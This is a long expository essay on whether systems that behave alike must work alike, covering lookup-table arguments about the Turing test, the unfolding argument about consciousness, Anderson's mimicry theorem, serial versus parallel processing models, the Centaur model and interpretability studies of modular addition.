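Block suggested that if matter somewhere is infinitely divisible, the tapes might fit into a space the size of a head. Shieber answers that, according to current physics, a region's surface area limits how much information it can hold, however finely matter divides.

Shieber's argument works only if the programmers cannot predict the questions. A table for a published test with 1,000 questions in a fixed order needs only 1,000 replies, which any phone could store. Good performance is therefore very strong evidence against a table in open conversation, but weak evidence on a fixed test. Openly published language models with fewer than 10¹² weights can converse sensibly for much longer than 140 words, so they cannot be storing a reply to every possible conversation. They may still have memorised many shorter passages.

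In *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, McDermott (2013) tried to keep the table small by restricting what the judge could type. He allowed 500 characters per message, made up mostly of the 10,000 most common words. This still leaves about 10³⁶⁷ possible messages at each turn, so a table of replies to the judge's opening message alone would not fit in the universe. Over fifty turns, there are about 10¹⁸³⁵⁰ possible sequences of messages, though McDermott gives 10¹⁷⁵⁰⁰.

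Programmers could shrink the table with shortcuts. If the judge says "My name is Pradeep", for example, the machine could store the name and insert it later, instead of keeping a separate tree for every possible name. Block thought that a fairly small number of trees and some tricks like this might do as well as most people would. McDermott doubts this because no known set of tricks reduces 10¹⁷⁵⁰⁰ by much. To reduce it enough, programmers would have to deal with grammar, knowledge and the way conversations move between topics. They would then be doing ordinary AI research, and the result would no longer be a trivial program.

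McDermott mainly argues that even the full table might be intelligent. Suppose cognitive scientists write a program that models a human mind. A second program could convert it into a table automatically, without a team of clever writers, just as running an adding program on every pair of numbers would produce a table of sums. McDermott regards the table as an optimised version of the original program, and concludes that anyone who attributes mental states to the original should attribute them to the table too. This answers Block's remark that all the intelligence belongs to the programmers. But the conversion is guaranteed to preserve only the inputs and outputs, and Block denies that these are enough for intelligence.

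The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has discussed, without endorsing, a more radical idea that he finds interesting: a compact program could count as sentient because it is compact, while an exponentially large table with the same behaviour would not. Block considers a similar proposal, that intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly without an exponential explosion of search. He replies that anyone who adopts it has already accepted psychologism, because it sets a condition on the internal process. He also thinks it may exclude humans, since our brains may use some exponential methods and only delay the explosion for long enough to be useful.

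### What time and memory can exclude

The time a system takes to answer limits how much work it can have done. Suppose a method needs 2ⁿ steps for an input of n digits, and the hardware performs a trillion steps per second. An input of 100 digits would take about 40 billion years, so an answer within a second rules the method out. A late answer rules out much less, because a fast mechanism can delay its output. For example, a machine could run quicksort and hold back the sorted list until insertion sort would have finished.

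Even a lookup table can imitate human delays. McDermott imagines asking Aunt Bertha for 347 + 702 and then for 40803 divided by 203. She would probably need longer for the division, so answering both at the same speed would reveal the machine. He therefore stores a time with every character of every reply, so that the machine pauses before the harder answer and perhaps again in the middle of a sentence. The extra storage is modest unless the judge's timing also matters, in which case it grows enormously. A judge could type "Mary had a little lamb" once slowly and once quickly, then ask which was which. To answer, the table would need a separate branch for every rhythm in which someone could type each message.

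If a table for ten-digit addition lists its 10²⁰ sums in order, a search that halves the remaining entries at each step finds the right one in about 67 steps. A time limit would therefore not rule out the table, but a memory limit would. However, a large memory does not show that a device contains such a table, because the device may use very little of that memory.

These inferences depend on knowing something about the hardware. Insertion sort can keep up with quicksort on a list of a thousand numbers if it runs on a processor 25 times faster. For brains, physiology provides a rough limit. A neuron needs a few milliseconds to respond to its inputs, and people can recognise a familiar object in about half a second. Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard inferred in 1982 that the brain must do this in no more than about a hundred sequential steps. This limit excludes programs that need thousands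 of neural steps one after another, but allows vast numbers of neurons to work at the same time. Psychologists' reaction-time experiments also depend on assumptions about how long each step takes.

Emulators are much harder to rule out than tables. Suppose an efficient emulator needs 40 times as many steps as the original, which answers in one second. On hardware 100 times faster, the emulator would finish in 0.4 seconds and could wait another 0.6 before answering. An observer could rule it out only by knowing that the available hardware is too slow, or has too little memory to hold both a description of the original and the original's data.

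Block's other examples are emulators of this kind. He imagines a computer that reproduces a person's behaviour by calculating the movements of every particle in the person's body. Others simulate the person's neurons or apply a complete psychological theory. None of them needs a stored reply for each conversation, and continuing for another hour may only require solving the same equations again, so the size argument against tables does not apply to them. Block suggested that they would arguably not be intelligent either, though Shieber reports that Block told him in 2002 that this suggestion went too far.

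### The unfolding argument

In 2019 Adrien Doerig and colleagues used a form of emulation that needs few resources to argue against some theories of consciousness. Their argument concerns recurrent neural networks, in which signals can loop back to units they have already passed through. In a feed-forward network, signals travel only from one layer to the next.

Suppose a recurrent network updates all its units once per step, using their previous values and the latest input. If the network runs for a fixed number of steps, an engineer can unfold it by making one copy of all its units for each step. The first copy receives the first input and passes its values to the second copy, which also receives the second input, and so on. Connections that looped back in the original lead forward to the next copy. Each copy does what the original did at that step, so the outputs are the same.

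A recurrent network of 100 units that runs for 1,000 steps can be unfolded into a feed-forward network of 100 × 1,000 = 100,000 units. If each step brings one new input of 0 or 1, a lookup table for the same behaviour needs 2¹⁰⁰⁰ entries for the last step alone, or about 10³⁰¹. Doubling the number of steps doubles the size of the unfolded network but squares the size of the table. However, the unfolded network has only enough layers for 1,000 steps, while the original can continue past that point.

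Doerig and colleagues aimed the argument mainly at neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory. In this theory, a system is more conscious the more its parts influence one another as a whole, beyond what they do separately. A purely feed-forward network scores zero, however it behaves. They also aimed the argument at recurrent processing theory, which holds that we become conscious of something we see when signals return from later visual areas of the brain to earlier ones.

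According to the argument, scientists find out whether someone is conscious of a stimulus from what the person says or does. Any recurrent system has a feed-forward counterpart that would say and do the same. Measuring brain activity cannot settle which of the two is conscious, because scientists would first need to know which kinds of activity go with consciousness, and they learn this from reports. If defenders of these theories accept the feed-forward system's reports, the theories are false. If they reject those reports, no experiment can show whether they are right.

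Defenders of integrated information theory, including Naotsugu Tsuchiya, replied that behaviour is not the only evidence. A theory can start from what each of us knows about experience from our own case. Scientists can then test it on human brains, where they have good reason to trust reports, and use it to judge systems whose reports they do not trust. The cerebellum, for example, contains most of the brain's neurons, yet people who lose it remain conscious. According to the theory, this is because the cerebellum lacks the right kind of loops. In 2022 Doerig and two of his original co-authors answered that first-person experience does not help, because the unfolded system would describe its experience in the same words.

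The reply still has some force, because scientists often test a theory where they can and then apply it where they cannot. But a rival theory might fit the human evidence equally well and give the opposite answer about the feed-forward network. The unfolding argument shows that researchers could not use the network's own reports to choose between the two theories, though they might have other reasons to prefer one.

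Physical limits are a stronger objection to lookup tables than to unfolding. The blogger julianrdcosta raises this objection in *Any Realizable Implementation of a Sufficiently Large Lookup Table Must Be Conscious*, against the neuroscientist Erik Hoel, who argued that one can construct non-conscious substitutes for language models. The post points out that only a physical table, not an abstract one, has any behaviour. The difference hardly matters for multiplying single digits. A circuit that calculates the product needs about 1,500 transistors and a memory with 100 stored answers needs about 3,000, so either fits in a calculator, but a physical table for conversation is impossible.

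An unfolded network does not have this problem. Even a brain with 86 billion neurons, updated every millisecond for an hour, would unfold into about 3 × 10¹⁷ units. That is far beyond present engineering, and real neurons do not update in discrete steps, but it is far smaller than 10¹⁴⁷⁷. Anyone who dismisses the unfolded network because of its size would have to explain why being a few million times larger than the original rules it out.

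Johannes Kleiner and Hoel argued in 2021 that the problem also affects the rivals of integrated information theory. Experimenters test a theory of consciousness by comparing its predictions, which are based on a system's workings, with the experience they infer from the system's reports. If someone can change the workings without changing the reports, the prediction may change while the inferred experience stays the same. The prediction must then conflict with the reports either before or after the change. According to global workspace theory, for instance, information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it to many specialised processes, but a system could give the same reports without any such broadcast. A theory can avoid this conflict if its predictions are based on the reports alone, but then they will always match the reports and no experiment can count against the theory.

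If this is right, the unfolding argument would leave almost no testable theory of consciousness, which is a reason to doubt its premise that a report is equally good evidence whatever produces it. When another person says "I saw a flash", we trust the report partly because that person is built like us. This reason is much weaker for a system that an engineer has built to give the same reports by other means.

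### Whether inputs and outputs are enough for a mind

In *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, Pelczar argues that the right input–output organisation is enough for a mind, whatever lies between the inputs and outputs. In a brain, this organisation is the way the neurons that send signals to the body depend on earlier states of the neurons that receive signals from the body. Pelczar holds that having beliefs and being intelligent consist in having the right input–output organisation. He makes a weaker claim about conscious experience, that the laws of nature connect it to that organisation.

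Pelczar's version of Block's machine replaces a person's brain with a computer and a huge number of spreadsheets. Each row lists a pattern of signals from the senses, the commands to send to the muscles, and the number of the sheet to open next. With only one sheet, the machine would always respond to the same input in the same way, and could never learn. With many sheets, the open sheet acts as the machine's internal state, as in Moore's sealed machines. Pelczar accepts that the universe does not have the resources to build this machine, but thinks it would have a mind if it existed.

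The philosophers David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson object that someone has written down all of this machine's responses in advance, so its earlier states do not shape its later ones as our thoughts do. Pelczar replies that the earlier states do shape the later ones, because which sheet is open now depends on everything that has happened so far. He also imagines a demon who wrote down every possible state of your brain before you were born and moves your brain from one to the next according to your experience. He argues that you would still have beliefs.

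Pelczar also doesn't think that inefficiency counts against having a mind. Warm-blooded animals use more energy than cold-blooded ones to keep a suitable temperature, but they still regulate it. There could be beings with our abilities and far more efficient brains, but we would still be intelligent. This is a good reply to those who define intelligence partly by efficiency, but it doesn't affect Shieber's argument, which uses size only to work out which mechanisms could be present.

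Pelczar's positive case rests partly on evolution. Natural selection favours brains for the behaviour they produce, and affects their internal wiring mainly through that behaviour. Since brains also evolved to think, he infers that thinking is a matter of input–output organisation. But he concedes that the argument leaves some room for Block's view that thinking is partly a matter of how the brain produces the behaviour.

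Vorobeva, Tomkins-Flanagan and Kelly take the opposing view in *Behavioral Evidence is Still Insufficient to Identify Consciousness* (2025), arguing that attributing consciousness to a machine requires evidence about its internal processes and a theory of which processes matter. They point out that for any behavioural test, someone could in principle make a table that passes it. Shieber's calculation shows that this is a serious worry for a fixed test but a much smaller one for open conversation. Vorobeva and colleagues have a better argument in unfolded networks and other emulators, which could pass open-ended tests without being impossibly large.

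They also mention patients with locked-in syndrome, who are conscious but almost completely paralysed, so brain measurements may be the only good evidence of their consciousness. Pelczar's theory can accommodate these patients because he draws the boundary at the brain, and their brains may still send the right commands to muscles that do not respond. A doctor would have to record signals inside the patient's head to check this. Even if Pelczar is right that those signals are enough to show that the patient has a mind, they would not reveal what lies between the brain's inputs and outputs, because on his theory the same mind could depend on neurons or spreadsheets.

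## Can psychological models that fit the same behaviour be told apart?

Psychologists seldom know enough about the brain's memory and speed to rule out an emulator, so they have tried to use people's answers and reaction times to choose between mechanisms. In the early 1970s, Lynn Cooper and Roger Shepard showed people a letter at various tilts and asked whether it was normal or mirror-reversed. People took longer the further the letter was from upright, as if they had to turn a picture of it in their heads before answering.

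Allan Paivio, Stephen Kosslyn and others concluded that people store visual information in a separate, spatial format. Zenon Pylyshyn, John Anderson and others thought that the mind stores both visual and verbal information as propositions, which are abstract statements that can be true or false, for example that the knight attacks the king. But Anderson (1978), in *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery*, argued that no behavioural experiment could settle the matter for either side. His argument rests on a theorem about mimicry, in which one model exactly reproduces the predictions of another that has a different mechanism.

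### Anderson's theorem

A theory that people store pictures predicts almost nothing until it specifies what they do with the pictures. Anderson therefore describes a model as a set of possible internal representations and three kinds of process. Encoding (E) turns a stimulus into a representation, transformation (T) turns one representation into another, and decoding (D) turns a representation into a response. An experimenter observes the stimuli, responses and response times, but none of these processes.

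Now take a second theory with different representations and its own encoding, E\*. Suppose that a rule f gives every representation in the first theory a partner in the second, and never gives two of them the same partner. A computer must be able to work backwards from partner to original, which is the job of the inverse rule, f⁻¹. The two encodings must also agree, so that if a stimulus S produces E(S) in the first theory, it produces f(E(S)) in the second. Anderson calls this condition the preservation of internal distinctions. When it holds, the second model can use the processes

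T\* = f T f⁻¹ and D\* = D f⁻¹.

The operations in these formulas apply from right to left. Suppose T turns representation I₁ into I₂. The second model starts with f(I₁), translates it back into I₁, applies T to get I₂, and translates the result into f(I₂). To respond, it translates its last representation back and applies D. After every step, the second model's representation is f of the first model's, so the two models always give the same response.

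The translations take time, so the second model could be distinguishable from the first by its speed. If a step takes the first model 10 milliseconds and each of the second model's two translations takes 3, the second model has only 4 milliseconds left to carry out T. Anderson assumes that it can work that fast, because nobody knew enough about the brain to rule this out. He adds that the formula guarantees only that some matching process exists, and that in practice there is usually a simpler one that needs no translation.

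His example is letter rotation. In the picture model, a letter is a grid of 1s and 0s for filled and empty squares. The model turns the grid through a small angle at each step until the letter is upright, then compares it with a stored grid. The propositional model uses a list of statements about the letter's strokes. For a capital R, the list gives the length and shape of each of the six strokes, the angles between them, and the direction of each corner or endpoint from the middle of the upright stem.

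Suppose the R arrives tilted 30 degrees clockwise and each step turns it back by 10. In the propositional model the directions change like this:

| Step | Top of stem | Start of the bowl | End of the leg |
|---|---|---|---|
| (arrival) | 60° | 33° | 285° |
| 1 | 70° | 43° | 295° |
| 2 | 80° | 53° | 305° |
| 3 | 90° | 63° | 315° |

T\* only has to add 10 to each direction, because the lengths and the angles between strokes don't change, and the model never builds a grid. Both models need three steps for a tilt of 30 degrees and twelve for a tilt of 120, so they predict the same reaction times if their steps take equally long. They also give the same answers for mirror images. Once a reversed R is upright, its bowl starts at 117 degrees instead of 63, so it doesn't match the stored list.

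Gradual change is an extra assumption in either model, since a model could add 30 degrees to a list of angles in one step, and a computer can redraw a grid at a new angle in one operation. Anderson considers the assumption no more arbitrary in one model than in the other, and he seems right. The reaction times are evidence that the representation changes gradually, whatever its format.

The theorem shows less than it may seem to, because the intermediate states of the two models correspond one to one and occur in the same order. Buller defines this as strong equivalence, and by that definition the picture model and the propositional model carry out the same algorithm in different notations. Reaction times could still distinguish both from a model that recognises tilted letters directly, without turning them upright. Anderson takes a similar view, endorsing the attitude that the distinction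 between such closely matched models is almost meaningless.

### The critics

Hayes-Roth (1978), in *Distinguishing theories of representation*, argued that the theorem does not support Anderson's conclusions. The fallacies he lists include the beliefs that an invertible function links the corresponding states of rival theories, and that propositional models deserve equal credit because they can account for data that support image models. He also argued that differences in representation can change performance qualitatively.

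The objection about invertibility is strong because real encodings lose information, and different encodings may lose different information. Suppose a theory stores a letter as a ten-by-ten grid of squares. Two lines whose tilts differ by one degree may fill the same squares, and no later process can recover the difference. A list that records angles to the nearest degree preserves the difference. If people can tell the lines apart, the coarse grid is wrong, whatever processes the theorist adds to it. Anderson's condition excludes such pairs of theories from the theorem, so behaviour can refute a representation together with its encoding. His argument requires that a detailed enough list can capture everything in a given picture, which he took to be generally accepted.

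Pylyshyn published his own critique in 1979, although he shared Anderson's preference for propositions. He had long held that psychology is in the same position as physics, where some unformulated theory might always fit the evidence equally well, yet nobody infers that the facts can't be discovered. He also thought that psychologists had more evidence available than Anderson allowed. Buller reports that Pylyshyn's main evidence for choosing between programs that give the same answers was "relative complexity evidence", which shows which inputs are harder or slower than others. For example, insertion sort needs 999 comparisons for a list of a thousand numbers that is already in order. A simple quicksort that always takes the first number as its pivot needs 499,500 for the same list, because each pass removes only the pivot from the numbers left to sort. An observer who knew that each comparison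 took the same time could tell the two programs apart by timing them on sorted and shuffled lists.

Anderson's mimic reproduces these patterns too, if a theorist can set the speed of its operations at will. Pylyshyn wanted to remove that freedom. In his view, the mind has a fixed architecture whose basic operations are the same in every task, so a theorist who assumes very fast translation for letters must assume it for maps and faces as well. He also proposed that an operation cannot belong to this architecture if people's goals or beliefs about a task alter how it works. His approach helps only as far as psychologists can establish the architecture independently, which they had already found difficult.

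Anderson defended his position against both critics in *Further arguments concerning representations for mental imagery* (1979). In his original paper, he had already considered the complaint that the picture theory predicted the rotation results, while the propositional theory only accommodated them afterwards. Anderson answers that the picture theory rarely made rigorous predictions. People tended to feel that a result followed from the idea of a mental picture, and when they did derive it, they relied on assumptions about processes. A successful prediction therefore supports the representation and the processes together.

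He did not think psychologists should despair. They could build one model that accounted for a wide range of behaviour and leave open whether it or an equivalent model was true. If the model failed, all its equivalents would be refuted too. He thought no model at the time came close to explaining the existing results on imagery.

### Evidence other than behaviour

Anderson allowed that other kinds of evidence might narrow the choice. Watching the brain operate on pictures would settle the question, but the physiological evidence of the 1970s was much less direct. Damage to the right half of the brain tended to impair spatial tasks and damage to the left half verbal ones, which some psychologists took as a sign of two kinds of representation. Anderson replied that the two halves might store the same kind of propositions and differ only in their procedures. He cited an experiment in which people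 memorised faces and then compared them with test faces. They did better with faces shown on the left, whose image reaches the right half of the brain first, when the comparison was easy, and better with faces shown on the right when it was hard. The memorising was the same in both cases, so the difference probably lay in how people compared the faces.

Decades later, supporters of mental pictures pointed to brain scans showing that imagining an object activates visual areas laid out like a map of the visual field. Pylyshyn objected that activity in these areas does not show that their layout plays any role in imagining. Even with brain scans, Anderson's demand for direct observation was hard to meet.

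Anderson also considered parsimony and efficiency. Cooper's experiments suggested that complex shapes take no longer to match than simple ones, whereas verbal material takes longer to match as it becomes more complex. A model with a single propositional format could reproduce this difference only by assuming that the mind processes verbal material more slowly than it can. Anderson considered this outrageously inefficient, and since evolution should favour efficient processing, he counted it against the model. But he admitted that efficiency might show only that there were two or more formats, not what they were.

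He guessed that the mind uses three formats, for spatial, verbal and abstract information. He compared this to INTERLISP, a programming language whose designers had added arrays and strings to its original lists because lists were slow for some jobs. He adopted three such formats in his 1983 theory of cognition, although his theorem implies that the behavioural data did not require this choice.

### Serial and parallel processing

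Another dispute concerned whether people do mental tasks one after another or at the same time. Townsend (1990), in *Serial vs. Parallel Processing*, traces it to the nineteenth-century philosopher William Hamilton, who tossed dice onto his desk and tried to see at a glance how many dots were showing. A serial process finishes one item before starting the next, while a parallel process works on several items at once, though it may finish them at different times.

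In 1966, the psychologist Saul Sternberg published an influential experiment in which people memorised a few digits and then decided whether a test digit was one of them. Their reaction time rose almost linearly, by about 38 milliseconds for each extra digit memorised. Sternberg concluded that people check the memorised digits one at a time.

A parallel search can also slow down as digits are added, because it ends only when the slowest comparison does. Suppose each comparison takes 100 milliseconds on average and its duration follows an exponential distribution, described below. The average time to finish all of them is 100 milliseconds for one digit, 150 for two, 183 for three and 208 for four. This curve flattens out, so it does not fit Sternberg's straight line. But this calculation assumes that the number of comparisons under way does not affect the speed of each one. Suppose instead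 that the comparisons share a fixed total capacity, enough to finish 25 digits per second, and that whenever one finishes, the others take over its share. Then a comparison finishes every 40 milliseconds on average, however many remain, and the average total time rises in a straight line, by 40 milliseconds per digit.

Townsend and several other psychologists pointed this out around 1970. Twenty years later he was still complaining that researchers took a rising straight line as proof of serial processing, when it shows only that capacity is limited. A flat line is much better evidence for parallel processing. Some researchers acknowledged the problem but called the process serial by convention. Townsend objects that the next generation soon takes "as if serial" to mean "serial".

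With two items, A and B, we can work out the match exactly. Suppose two independent processes run in parallel, at rates of 2 per second for A and 1 per second for B. Each has an exponential finishing time, so its chance of finishing in the next instant depends only on its rate, not on how long it has been running. The first completion occurs at a rate of 2 + 1 = 3 per second, and it is A with probability 2/3 and B with probability 1/3. The unfinished process then continues at its old rate, as though it had just begun.

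To mimic this, a serial model takes A first with probability 2/3 and B first with probability 1/3. Its first stage has rate 3 whichever item it takes. If it took A first, its second stage works on B at rate 1, and if it took B first, its second stage works on A at rate 2. The average total time is

1/3 + (2/3 × 1) + (1/3 × 1/2) = 7/6 seconds,

and the parallel model has the same average. The whole spread of times agrees as well, and so does the order in which the items finish. An experimenter who recorded every completion on a million trials would still have no evidence for one model over the other.

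Parallel models cannot always mimic serial ones. Suppose a serial model completes its first item at rate 5 when it starts with A and at rate 3 when it starts with B. Parallel processes with constant rates cannot reproduce this, because their time to the first completion does not depend on which item finishes first. An experimenter who could observe the first completion could therefore rule out these parallel processes, but in most experiments only the final response can be observed.

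### The factorial method

Townsend recommends changing the difficulty of each subtask separately and examining how the effects combine. This builds on Sternberg's 1969 "additive factors" method. Suppose a person has to detect two lights, and the experimenter can dim either one to slow its detection. The interaction contrast is the average response time with both lights dim, minus the average with only the first dim, minus the average with only the second dim, plus the average with both bright.

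To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose detecting a bright light always takes 300 milliseconds and detecting a dim one always takes 400. The times below exclude the time taken to press the button.

| First light | Second light | Serial, both required | Parallel, both required | Parallel, first one suffices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bright | bright | 600 | 300 | 300 |
| dim | bright | 700 | 400 | 300 |
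| bright | dim | 700 | 400 | 300 |
| dim | dim | 800 | 400 | 400 |
| **Interaction contrast** | | **0** | **−100** | **+100** |

In the serial system, each dim light adds 100 milliseconds, whether or not the other is dim. When two parallel detections must both finish, a second dim light adds no further delay, because the person is already waiting for the first. When the quicker detection is enough, the response is delayed only if both lights are dim. Psychologists call these patterns additive, subadditive and superadditive. They also hold when detection times vary at random. Townsend reports a proof that all independent parallel processes produce subadditivity when both must finish, and he and Richard Schweickert extended such results to processes that influence one another.

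The contrast between averages can't separate a serial system that requires both lights from one that stops after the first light it detects, because it is zero for both. In 1995 Townsend and Georgie Nozawa showed how to separate them by calculating the same contrast at every moment from the proportion of trials still without a response. In the system that requires both lights, this contrast is −1 between 600 and 700 milliseconds, when people have responded only in the condition with both lights bright. It is +1 between 700 and 800 milliseconds, when they have yet to respond only in the condition with both lights dim, so the two parts cancel in the average. In the system that stops after one light, and takes either light first equally often, the contrast is zero throughout.

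The method depends heavily on selective influence, the assumption that each factor affects only its own subtask, as the exponential example shows. The parallel rates in that example are 2 for A and 1 for B. A harder version of A might halve its rate to 1, and a harder version of B might halve its rate to 0.5. If both subtasks must finish, the average times are 1.17 seconds with both fast, 1.5 with only A slow, 2.1 with only B slow and 2.33 with both slow. The contrast is −0.1 seconds, as the parallel architecture predicts.

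The serial mimic can still match all four conditions, but only if a change to A also changes how fast it processes B. When A's rate drops from 2 to 1, the rate of the serial model's first stage must drop from 3 to 2, even on trials when the model processes B first. This violates selective influence, the assumption that making A harder doesn't affect the processing of B. The reaction times count against the serial model only because the experimenter has made that assumption.

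That assumption is often reasonable. Dimming a light on the left, for example, plausibly affects only the detection of that light. But a dim light might also draw attention away from the other one, and then a serial system could give a subadditive result. Experimenters can check that each factor slows responses across the whole range of reaction times. If a factor doesn't, that is evidence against selective influence, but passing the check does not prove that the assumption holds.

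Additive results are also hard to interpret because they are failures to find an interaction, and Townsend questions whether some of the studies that reported additivity had enough statistical power to detect one. In 1979 James McClelland described a "cascade" system, in which each stage passes on partial results before it has finished, and showed that its effects can be nearly additive. Such a system is neither serial nor parallel in the traditional sense, so the factorial method could misclassify it.

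### Models of fast decisions

Selective influence also became the subject of a dispute over the two leading models of quick choices, such as deciding whether a cloud of dots is moving left or right. In Roger Ratcliff's diffusion model, a running total of evidence drifts noisily between two boundaries, and the person gives the answer assigned to the boundary that the total reaches first. In the linear ballistic accumulator of Scott Brown and Andrew Heathcote, each answer has its own total, which grows at a steady rate, and the person gives the answer whose total reaches a threshold first. In both models, the rate of growth varies from trial to trial. Both predict how often people choose each answer and how their reaction times are spread, and both fit a great deal of data.

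Matt Jones and Ehtibar Dzhafarov proved in 2014 that either model can match any possible pattern of choices and reaction times if modellers drop two assumptions. The first is that the growth rates vary across trials according to a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve. The second is that this distribution stays the same under certain experimental changes, especially instructions to be fast or accurate. Modellers usually assume that such instructions alter only the threshold.

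A simple accumulator shows why the two assumptions matter. Suppose a person answers "left" after exactly 0.4 seconds on 60 per cent of trials and "right" after exactly 0.5 seconds on the rest. In the model, both totals start at 0 and the threshold is 1. If "left" has a growth rate of 2.5 and "right" a rate of 0 on 60 per cent of trials, and "right" has a rate of 2 and "left" a rate of 0 on the others, the model reproduces the data perfectly. Growth rates can be chosen in the same way to fit any other data. The first assumption rules this method out, because a bell curve could not produce two isolated values.

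The second assumption limits how responses can change when the instructions change. If asking for accuracy only raises the threshold from 1 to 1.5, the times in this example become 0.6 and 0.75 seconds, and the person still answers "left" on 60 per cent of trials. But people generally make fewer errors when they take more care. A modeller who is free to choose new growth rates for each instruction can fit this drop in errors too.

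Heathcote, Eric-Jan Wagenmakers and Brown replied that this was unsurprising, because anyone can make a model unfalsifiable by giving its parameters arbitrarily flexible distributions. For that reason, they said, no one had proposed such a model in half a century. They argued that a complete model should be judged by whether it makes predictions that could fail. Philip Smith, Ratcliff and Gail McKoon objected that the diffusion model Jones and Dzhafarov had used to match the data contained almost no diffusion. Noise within each trial causes most of the variation in reaction times in the standard version, but it is negligible in the unfalsifiable version, where differences in growth rate between trials cause nearly all the variation.

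Jones and Dzhafarov answered that a minimum amount of noise would be a new assumption, introduced to save the model. They added that no one had presented the bell curve as a theoretical commitment either, and that there was no reason to insist on it without an account of what makes growth rates vary. They also reported a simulation in which models with different theoretical assumptions mimicked one another, even though the growth rates were the same across instructions, their distribution had only a single peak, and there was as much noise as in earlier fits.

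The critics are right that the models psychologists actually use can fail. But if a model passes its tests, the result supports all its assumptions together, including the bell curve. Psychologists usually want to conclude that people accumulate evidence up to a threshold, and for this they need to know that the model would fit worse without accumulation. Jones and Dzhafarov showed that they cannot take this for granted, since a different choice of distribution may produce the fit by itself.

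### Centaur

Marcel Binz, Eric Schulz and colleagues extended this kind of fitting to much of experimental psychology with Centaur, published in *Nature* in 2025. They started with Llama 3.1, an openly available language model from Meta with 70 billion weights, and trained a small set of additional weights on Psych-101. This dataset records more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments, all written out in ordinary language. The experiments include gambling tasks, memory tests and games in which people learn by trial and error which option pays best. Centaur predicts a participant's next choice from the instructions and everything the participant has done so far.

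Binz and colleagues tested Centaur on participants whose data they had left out of the training. It predicted their choices better than the original Llama did, and better than specialised psychological models in almost every experiment. It gave the choice a person actually made a probability of about 64 per cent (geometric mean), compared with about 57 per cent for the specialised models. It also predicted well when the researchers changed a task's cover story from spaceships to magic carpets, added a third option to a two-option gamble, and tried a kind of logical reasoning that was absent from the training data. After the training, its internal activity also predicted people's brain activity better, although the training included no brain scans.

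Binz and colleagues presented Centaur as a candidate for a unified model of human cognition. Olivia Guest and Andrea Martin had described the difficulty with such claims in 2023, when they examined how researchers argue from neural networks to brains. Many of these arguments have the form "if the model works like the mind, it will match human behaviour; it does match; therefore it works like the mind". This is the fallacy of affirming the consequent. The same reasoning would conclude from a wet street that it had rained, even though a street-cleaning lorry could have wet it.

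Most scientific reasoning is invalid in this strict sense, but evidence can support a hypothesis without proving it. A model's fit to the data makes a shared mechanism more probable if a model with different mechanisms would be less likely to fit. Suppose a model that shares people's mechanisms has a 90 per cent chance of fitting the data. If a model with different mechanisms has a 10 per cent chance, a good fit multiplies the odds of a shared mechanism by nine. If it has an 80 per cent chance, a good fit multiplies the odds by only about 1.1. Centaur is closer to the 80 per cent case, because large neural networks can approximate a huge range of functions and this one was trained on millions of human choices. It would probably predict further choices well whether or not it works as people do. Its success on new tasks is better evidence, because fewer mechanisms would achieve it, though the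 text Llama was trained on may already have contained much of the information behind that success.

Tests outside the training data can reveal more. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues gave Centaur a memory task in which people can usually repeat about seven digits. Centaur could repeat as many as 256, so fitting millions of choices had not given it the human limit. A transformer can access every digit in its input, so it doesn't need the limited memory store that seems to restrict how many digits people can repeat.

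Wei Liu and Nai Ding tested whether Centaur uses a task's instructions by replacing them with an instruction to always give the same letter. A person would have complied, but Centaur mostly kept predicting the choices people had made under the original instructions. It had apparently learned to rely on patterns in the earlier choices and answers.

Sabrina Namazova and colleagues had Centaur carry out whole experiments by itself. In the original tests, the model predicted each choice from a person's real earlier choices, so an early mistake could not affect later predictions. When it had to continue from its own choices, its behaviour diverged systematically from people's. Accurate prediction of the next choice is therefore a weaker condition than input–output equivalence, which would require the model to behave like a person throughout an experiment.

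Centaur can help psychologists even if it shares no mechanism with people. For example, Binz and colleagues studied how people choose between products rated by several experts. They asked another language model to suggest a strategy people might be using, and turned its suggestion into a simple formula. They then looked for choices that Centaur predicted well and the formula did not, since these probably contained a pattern the formula had missed. After they revised the formula, it predicted people's choices about as well as Centaur, and a psychologist could see how it worked.

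## Do neural networks that behave alike work alike?

People who study artificial neural networks have an advantage over psychologists, because they can read every weight in a network and change any part of it to see what happens. They still don't know in advance what they will find, because engineers choose how a network learns but not what it learns, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability. Researchers in this field try to work out a trained network's mechanism from its weights and internal activity. They often use modular addition as a test case, because it is so simple that they can train hundreds of networks to do it perfectly and then compare them.

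### Clocks and pizzas

Modular addition is addition on a clock face. Three hours after ten o'clock is one o'clock, so 10 + 3 = 1 modulo 12. In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong, Liu and colleagues trained small transformers to add modulo 59 and reported that models with slightly different designs learned different algorithms.

Both algorithms start by placing the numbers at equal intervals around a circle. With 12 numbers each interval is 30 degrees, so 10 sits at 300 degrees and 3 at 90. The clock algorithm, which Neel Nanda and colleagues had already described, adds the angles. The total is 390 degrees, which is the same position as 30 degrees, where the 1 sits. A network stores each position as two coordinates, the cosine and sine of its angle, so to add angles it needs the rule

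cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

and a similar rule for the sine. Both rules multiply a coordinate of one number by a coordinate of the other.

The pizza algorithm averages the two points instead. The midpoint between 10 and 3 lies inside the circle, in the direction of 15 degrees. The midpoint between 0 and 1 lies in the same direction but further out, and the midpoint between 5 and 8 lies opposite, at 195 degrees. Every pair that adds up to 1 has its midpoint on this line through the centre. Pairs that add up to 2 have theirs on the line at 30 degrees, and so on. The lines cross the disc like cuts through a pizza. To find the sum, the network only has to identify which line the midpoint is on. This takes absolute values but no multiplication, and two ReLU units can produce an absolute value, since |x| = max(0, x) + max(0, −x).

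The pizza algorithm fails for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. On a clock face, the centre is halfway between 1 and 7 and also halfway between 2 and 8, so the halfway point can't distinguish a sum of 8 from a sum of 10. With 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite, though 0 and 29 come close. The trained networks use several circles with the numbers in different orders, and on a circle with steps twice as large, 0 and 29 are next to each other. When Zhong and colleagues removed all but one circle from a pizza network, its accuracy fell to 32.8 per cent. With three circles it was 91.4 per cent.

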